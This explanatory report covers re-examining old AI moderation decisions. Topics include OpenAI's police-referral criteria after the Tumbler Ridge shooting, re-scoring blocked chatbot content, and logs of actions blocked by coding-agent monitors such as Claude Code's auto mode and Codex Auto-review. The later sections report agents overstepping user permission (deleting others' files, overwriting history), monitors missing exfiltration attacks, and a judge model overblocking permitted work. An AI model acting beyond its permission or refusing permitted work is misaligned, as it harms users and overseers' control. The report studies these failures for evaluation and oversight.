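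On February 26, two days after a tense meeting with Canadian ministers, O'Leary wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. She said OpenAI had begun revising its criteria for contacting the police "several months ago", with help from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier version, under which reviewers could refer "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The revised criteria allow for a user who poses a risk without mentioning a target, weapon or date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's first account to the police if it discovered the account today.

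On that timeline, OpenAI had probably loosened its criteria for contacting the police before the attack, while the old flag was still on record. If it had then reviewed the accounts it had recently banned for violence, it might have reported Van Rootselaar in time. This is the strongest argument for re-examining old flags, but it depends on when the criteria changed, and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that the company would not say exactly when that was. The police might also have found no grounds to intervene.

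Hindsight is also a problem. The people who decided in February 2026 that the account met the new criteria knew that its owner had killed eight people. OpenAI could test their judgment by mixing her messages with those from other accounts it banned in June 2025 and giving them all to reviewers who didn't know the case. If those reviewers also referred 300 of the other accounts, it would be much less impressive that the new criteria would have caught hers.

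### Canada's request to reopen old cases

The following week, Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by video. Solomon said afterwards that he had asked OpenAI to apply its new standards retroactively and that Altman had agreed. OpenAI would review previously flagged cases, he said, and report any that met the new criteria to the RCMP. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed other steps the two men had discussed but did not specifically confirm this one.

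OpenAI's later statements haven't settled the matter. In April, Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described how staff review flagged conversations and when they contact the police, but did not mention old cases. Neither OpenAI nor the Canadian government appears to have published how many old cases the company has reviewed or how many it has reported.

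British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and about the chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar. The company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

The province's lawsuit, filed in San Francisco in September, seeks damages and an order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. More than 30 survivors and victims' families are also suing.

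### How many people the police would visit

Applying broader criteria to old flags would mostly produce reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a company has flagged 100,000 accounts for violence, and 10 of the owners are planning an attack. If the new criteria pick out 8 of those 10 and 1 percent of everyone else, the company would report about 1,000 harmless people along with the 8, or about 125 for each person planning an attack.

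The ratio of harmless to dangerous people rises as the flags get older, because people who meant to act soon have either done so or given up. If the number still planning an attack halves every six months, the same 100,000 flags would lead the police to only two dangerous people after a year, and to about 500 harmless people for each one.

Van Dort warns that a police visit can startle people and escalate until somebody gets hurt. She would reduce the number of visits by having companies send serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. Her model is the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material. A tipline could also handle a large batch of old cases more consistently than police forces in different places. But the company would have to disclose far more conversations to the tipline than the experts would pass on.

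Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has a more basic objection. He told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy, and compared monitoring chatbots to asking Google to read everyone's email and report on it. Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, rejects the comparison because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Her point is about what a chatbot may encourage someone to do, and it doesn't make a year-old conversation better evidence of what that person is planning now.

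Old conversations are also legally harder to report. Van Dort explains that neither Canadian nor US law required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. The US Stored Communications Act generally prohibits providers from giving customers' messages to the authorities, with an exception for emergencies that require disclosure "without delay". A company would struggle to describe a months-old conversation as an emergency unless it had some sign that the danger was current.

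One such sign would be the same person opening a new account and returning to the same subject. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account only after the killings, although it had a system for detecting banned users who came back. A company with limited staff might therefore prevent more violence by searching for banned users' new accounts than by sending every old flag to the police. It could start with the most recent flags but would have to go back at least several months, since Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after OpenAI banned her.

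### Rules that did not exist at the time

Criminal law treats new rules differently depending on whether they help or harm the accused. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, forbids states from convicting people of acts that were not crimes when they committed them. But if lawmakers later reduce the penalty for an offense, the same article entitles the offender to the lighter one. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that one reason to ban retroactive crimes is that nobody can obey a rule that doesn't exist yet.

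AI companies aren't bound by the treaty, but Fuller's reason applies to their users too. Suppose the pharmacology student asks about atropine while the policy allows it, and the company forbids such questions in 2028. The company can block the student's next question about atropine, but it shouldn't add a strike to the student's account for the old one.

When YouTube introduced its election rule in December 2020, it similarly at first removed videos that broke the rule without giving the channels strikes. Separating removal from strikes also helps with older videos. The commentator Tim Pool complained that YouTube had removed one of his episodes as medical misinformation three years after it aired. If the rule was newer than the episode, YouTube could still justify removing the episode because people could still watch it, but a strike would have been much harder to justify.

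A report to the police is harder to classify because it is meant to prevent harm, not to punish. Courts have had to decide whether other preventive measures count as punishment. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the US Supreme Court let Alaska add people to its sex offender registry for crimes they had committed before the registry existed, because it considered registration a civil measure to protect the public. In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Germany for extending a man's preventive detention beyond the ten-year limit that applied when he committed his crime. The court considered the detention a penalty, although German law did not.

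By that reasoning, a call from a mental health worker about an old conversation would be much easier to defend than an arrest. Van Rootselaar's case is also easier than most, because she had already broken OpenAI's rules in June 2025 and the company later changed only its criteria for telling the police. But people decide what to type partly based on what a company says it will report. A user who confided violent thoughts when OpenAI promised to refer only imminent threats could fairly object if the company applied a broader standard to that conversation a year later.

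### Re-scoring, step by step

To find out which old decisions a new policy would change, a company has to re-score its stored items, unless only the threshold has changed. If the threshold rose from 0.50 to 0.70, the company can search its records for blocks with scores between the two and reverse them, including the student's, without reading the items.

A rewritten policy takes more work, and the company needs the text. Suppose policy version 4 restricts toxicology questions and version 5 allows ordinary coursework. The company could proceed as follows:

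1. Save the exact wording of both policies, along with the classifier versions and thresholds, and change nothing until the comparison is finished.
2. Run the new filter on every stored item, including the earlier messages and files that the old filter read.
3. List the items on which the new decision differs from the old one.
4. Have people judge a random sample of the changed decisions, and another of the unchanged ones, without telling them what either filter decided.
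5. Choose a remedy for each kind of reversal.

The company should also run the old filter again in the second step. A conventional classifier should give the same text the same score every time, but one built on a language model may not. If the old filter now passes 100 items that it originally blocked, some of the changes on the list were not caused by the new policy.

Suppose the company has 10,000 stored blocks. The new filter would pass 3,000 of them and block the other 7,000. Reviewers then judge 300 from each group under policy 5:

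| New filter's decision | Stored blocks | Share of the sample that policy 5 allows | Estimated number that policy 5 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3,000 | 95% | 2,850 |
| Block | 7,000 | 10% | 700 |

If the company followed the new filter, it would reverse about 150 blocks that it should keep and leave in place about 700 that it should reverse. It could not work out either number from the list of changed decisions alone. The 150 wrong reversals would matter little if the company is only clearing strikes, but a great deal if it plans to send people the answers it once withheld.

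Reviewers could also judge the same sample under policy 4 to separate the filter's errors from the effects of the policy change. Suppose policy 4 already allowed about 1,000 of the 2,850 questions. The filter blocked those by mistake, and the users who asked them deserved a correction even if the policy had never changed. The company had deliberately blocked the other 1,850 and later changed its mind. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, a comparison like this could have shown how many people each kind of block had affected.

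A store of blocked items is enough to check what looser rules would now allow. It can't show what stricter rules would newly forbid, because it lacks the conversations that passed. The company doesn't need to re-score the stored items after every small edit to the rules. If it keeps the text long enough, it could do so once or twice a year, covering only the categories whose rules have changed.

### Filters that read the policy

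A conventional classifier learns a policy from labeled examples, so when the policy changes, the company needs new examples and has to retrain the classifier before it can re-score anything. Some newer filters take the written policy as an input instead. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. An operator gives the model a policy and an item to check, and the model decides whether the item breaks the policy and explains its reasoning. Zentropi, a company that makes moderation software, offers a similar model called CoPE.

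These models make re-scoring much easier. The company can submit the student's question twice, once with policy 4 and once with policy 5, and compare the decisions. The model stays the same, so a changed decision usually comes from the changed wording. The company could also test a draft policy on the questions it blocked last month before adopting it. If a new sentence about coursework also let through 40 questions about dosing someone without their knowledge, the staff could rewrite it before any user was affected.

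OpenAI warned that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its policy-reading models, which are also slow and expensive to run on all traffic. Speed and expense matter less for re-scoring, because the company is checking only stored items and no user is waiting for a reply. Accuracy is still a problem, since a model may apply the phrase "ordinary coursework" differently from the people who wrote it. The model's explanation also may not reflect what led to its decision, so people would still have to review samples.

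Old policies are worth keeping for the same reason. They contain no personal information and take up almost no space. With a filter that reads a written policy, an auditor in 2030 could check a 2026 block against the exact 2026 rules, as long as someone still had the blocked question.

### Quarantined files

Antivirus software has long been able to recheck files it has rejected. When it finds a suspicious file, it can move the file into quarantine, a protected folder where the file can't run, instead of deleting it. The developer then sends out new virus definitions, the data that the software uses to recognize malware. Some business products, including ESET's, can then scan the quarantine again and restore any file that now passes.

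Quarantine is valuable because malware definitions are sometimes wrong. In September 2012, an update caused Sophos's antivirus software to identify its own updating program as malware. Sophos quickly issued a correction, but where customers had set the software to delete or move suspicious files, it had disabled the program it needed to download that correction.

Quarantine works better for files than for questions. A spreadsheet is usually just as useful if it is restored a week later. The quarantine is normally on the owner's computer or network, so the antivirus company doesn't gain a new collection of private files. The user also tends to notice that the file is missing.

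A chatbot company could still copy part of this arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep personal chats until the user deletes them, so the student's blocked question may stay in the student's history for years. After a policy change, the company could re-score the blocked questions in users' histories and mark the ones it would now answer. The student could ask again with one click, and the company would not need to keep another copy. This would leave out anyone who had deleted the chat, which is presumably what they wanted.

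### What a late reversal can repair

An answer about atropine is of little use to a student who took the exam a year ago. Clearing a record or reopening an account can still help after a long delay:

| What the decision led to | What the company can do a year later | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| A blocked question | Answer it | The exam the student has already taken |
| A strike on an account | Delete the strike and lift any penalty based on it | The time the user spent under the penalty |
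| A banned account | Reopen it, with its contents if the company kept them | Work the user has lost or had to redo |
| A removed post or channel | Put it back, with its subscribers | The audience it would have had at the time |
| A report to the police | Tell the police that the report was mistaken | A search or visit that has already happened |

Strikes need particular attention because companies add them up. Anthropic, for example, lists repeated violations of its policy as a reason for banning an account. Suppose a company bans users after three violations, and its new policy allows two of the three messages that led to a ban. Those two blocks may have seemed too trivial to appeal, but without them the ban has no basis. The company should therefore recalculate penalties as well as review individual decisions. It also needs to correct stored labels, or a future filter may learn to reject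 messages that the company now allows.

Someone also has to start the process. YouTube leaves that to banned creators, who must log in to their terminated channel and look for the option to apply. After California legalized recreational cannabis in 2016, people with old cannabis convictions could ask a court to reduce or dismiss them, but most never did. In 2018 the state passed a law requiring its justice department to find the eligible cases. An AI company could do the same with strikes, since it has the records and can clear the strikes itself.

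Telling users that a rejection has been reversed requires more care. If the company emails a user to say it will now answer last year's question about an overdose, a parent or employer who shares the inbox could see the message. A notice inside the account is safer, and it doesn't have to repeat the question.

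## Whether an AI agent's blocked action can be judged again later

A reviewer can usually judge a blocked question from the conversation around it. A blocked action is harder to judge, because the harm it would have done depends on the computer the agent was using. Deleting a file can be routine or disastrous, depending on what the file was, who authorized the deletion and whether anyone made a copy first. The command shows little of this, and these facts may change within days.

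*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. In two workspaces, the agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, which follows instructions stored in a separate file. Those instructions delete only files the agent can regenerate in one workspace, but delete the source code and its entire history in the other. Someone who saw only the logged command couldn't tell which files it would delete.

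Whether an action should be blocked can also depend on permission. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed each of 50 operations in four situations, two lawful and two forbidden. A refund, for example, is allowed while an employee holds delegated authority to issue it, but not after someone revokes that authority. Three security specialists independently labeled all 200 cases and agreed unanimously on 186. People can therefore judge actions consistently from a written record, at least in fictional cases that supply all the evidence of permission.

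### What the log of a blocked deletion must hold

Suppose a researcher, Mira, has moved a project to a new folder and asks a coding agent to delete the old one. The filter blocks the deletion, and the log contains these fields:

| Field | What the log shows | What might be true if the field were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | `rm -rf "$OLD"` (delete a folder and everything in it) | The agent was going to delete a single file |
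| Arguments | `$OLD` stands for `/home/mira/atlas-old` | It stood for Mira's whole home folder |
| User's instructions | "Delete atlas-old. Everything I need is in atlas-new." | Mira had asked only for a list of old folders |
| Permissions | Mira owns the folder and may delete it | It belonged to a colleague |
| State of the folder | No unsaved changes | It held a week of work that existed nowhere else |
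| Earlier steps | The agent checked that the copy was complete | The copying had failed halfway |
| Filter's reason | Irreversible deletion of files older than the session | The filter had crashed without judging the command |

A reviewer with the complete log would conclude that the block was a mistake. If the log left out the state of the folder, a careful reviewer would uphold the block, because the deletion might have destroyed unsaved work.

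A missing message can also make a correct block look wrong. If Mira had added "Wait until I've checked the figures," the block would have been right, but a log with only her first message wouldn't show why. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's classifier can lose such a limit when the program condenses a long conversation, so the log should keep the original messages.

The filter's reason affects whether the block counts as an error of judgment, though not whether the deletion was safe. When Jing and colleagues asked one small model for structured reviews, it failed to give a usable decision in 117 to 124 of 160 cases, depending on the run. Each failure stopped the operation just as a real denial would have.

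The filter has to record a blocked action itself, because the action never reaches its target. In one test in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a filter denied an agent's attempt seven times, and the attempt appeared in the filter's log but not in the target system's. According to OpenAI (2026), ordinary security logs also mostly show what happened, such as a file changing, but not why the agent did it or what the user wanted.

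Even a log with the right fields can cut off their contents. One format that Anthropic documents truncates any string in an action's arguments after 512 characters. If an agent tried to delete 40 folders with 30-character paths in one command, the log would keep only about the first 17. A reviewer might see only temporary folders and not learn that the last folder in the command held the project.

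### How often Claude Code's auto mode is wrong

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented case of a company blocking agent actions with a classifier. Some actions, such as reading files and editing them inside the project, mostly skip the classifier. For the rest, a fast first stage errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these error rates:

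| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the wrongful blocks but also lets through a larger share of the dangerous actions. Even if only 0.4 percent of harmless actions are blocked, most blocks could be mistakes if dangerous actions are as rare as harmful requests were in the chatbot example.

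The 17 percent is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The set is small because Anthropic needed real cases in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterward. Anthropic could build the set only because records of those actions still existed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

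Anthropic published further results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most plans. In one test, it showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command during a coding task. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In a separate test with synthetic attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic did this mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work, which a later reviewer of a blocked action would also need.

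### What happens after a denial

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. In most sessions, the reason is just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude carries on with the task. Anthropic's earlier engineering article said such runs would stop.

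Anthropic lists most denied actions under a "Recently denied" tab, where the user can read a blocked command and press a key to tell Claude it may try again. Mira could also approve the deletion in her next message if she named the folder. In auto mode, some blocks, including those for sending secrets outside the organization, remain whatever the user says.

When the classifier gives no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action but the tab doesn't list it, so the tab undercounts the interruptions. A user who wants a more lasting record can set up a program that receives the exact input of each denied action. That would capture Mira's command, but she would have to record the state of the folder separately.

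OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar system called Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

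OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1 percent of the requests in a sample of real traffic and caught 90.3 percent of synthetic actions that overstepped the user's wishes. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because some of the 0.9 percent of requests that the reviewer denied may have been dangerous, and because Anthropic collected real overstepping actions.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex keeps up to ten recent denials per conversation. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the action again and may still refuse it. Codex also reports timeouts separately from denials, which would help anyone counting mistakes later.

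### Judging recorded actions a second time

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did something close to re-scoring. They recorded actions proposed by Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, then resubmitted them to the filters without carrying them out. In many of the tasks, they deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. In the original runs, Claude Code's filter allowed 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. Codex's filter allowed 78 of 84 out-of-bounds actions.

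These rates are much worse than the companies' own, partly because the tasks were so ambiguous. Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent's tools had returned. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The filter approved deleting another person's files, then blocked the same action once the request included an ownership rule.

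Stating the rules improved decisions in both directions:

| Product | Out-of-bounds actions allowed, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so real instructions would probably help less. But the result suggests that a company re-scoring old actions would benefit a lot if it had recorded who was allowed to do what.

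A later reviewer may also need evidence that the original filter didn't have. Claude Code's classifier requests leave out the output of the agent's tools so that hostile text in a file can't manipulate the classifier. But if an agent cancels a computing job by number, the job's owner may appear only in earlier tool output. In a common test procedure that stated the rules, models missed 60 percent of the out-of-bounds cancellations without that output and 4 percent with it. A reviewer should therefore judge separately whether the action was permitted and whether the filter had enough information to tell.

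The verdicts also varied between runs. In three rounds of judging the same 24 actions, Claude Code's filter allowed 13, 10 and then 16. A company that re-scores old actions would therefore need to rerun the old filter too.

Switching to a stronger model can make a filter look better than it is. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the filter allowed one out-of-bounds action instead of ten. But the model refused every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

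### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on the organization using the system.

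These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the duties won't cover most blocked coding actions, including Mira's deletion, because ordinary programming isn't on the high-risk list. They would cover an agent that screens job applicants. If a filter stopped that agent from rejecting everyone over 50, the attempt would probably count as an event relevant to identifying risks, although Article 12 doesn't mention blocked actions.

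The Act also specifies little about what each entry must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. An employer might comply by recording only that the filter blocked a rejection at 10:42, but nobody could judge the case again from that entry alone.

### Signed evidence of refused attacks

Unlike Kamimura's July 2026 Internet-Draft on signed refusal records, *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) covers agents' refused actions, but only in staged attacks. An operator runs a published set of attacks against its own system, then signs a file containing each refusal message and the full event log. Outsiders can check the log for any sign that the forbidden action took place. Each run has a new code that affects details in the log, so the operator can't pass off an old run as a new one.

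These files could show that a system refused particular attacks, but not that it wrongly blocked Mira. The operator vouches for its own test, and the file doesn't prove that the operator tested the same version its customers use. The draft is one person's submission and expires on January 22, 2027.

### Files and screens in the log

A log detailed enough for a fair review could expose much more than a blocked question does. Mira's folder might contain interviews with people who have never used an AI agent. If an agent operates a computer by clicking, a reviewer can't interpret "Click at 640, 410" without seeing the screen, but a screenshot might also show a patient's file or a colleague's message. Recording the name of the program and the label on the button would often be enough.

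How much content a reviewer needs to see depends on the action. The reviewer may be able to judge a blocked deletion from the folder's owner, its dates and whether it held unsaved work, without opening any files. For a blocked upload, the reviewer may have to read the document to tell whether it was confidential.

Wu and colleagues' system records less. It runs each command in an isolated container, which it can restore if it blocks the command, and writes a short report of the effects. In one case it reduced 165 kilobytes of raw records to 3.4 kilobytes. The report showed that a script had read a password file and tried to connect to the internet, but left out the passwords. Reports can still include excerpts from small text files that a command changed.

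Companies can also leave sensitive fields out of logs by default. Anthropic lets organizations export records of Claude Code's activity to their own logs. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that this export is optional and omits prompts and the arguments of actions unless the organization chooses to include them. Those defaults protect developers' work, but without Mira's instructions or the name of the folder, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the block was a mistake.

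Keeping the full record on the user's machine would avoid some of this conflict. Codex stores its reviewer's transcripts there by default, so Mira could decide whether to share one for a review. The filter stopped the deletion, so the folder may still be there, and a reviewer who acted within days could inspect it with her permission instead of relying on a stored copy. A year later, the company could still correct its count of mistaken blocks, but it shouldn't run the old command, since Mira may have put new work in the folder.
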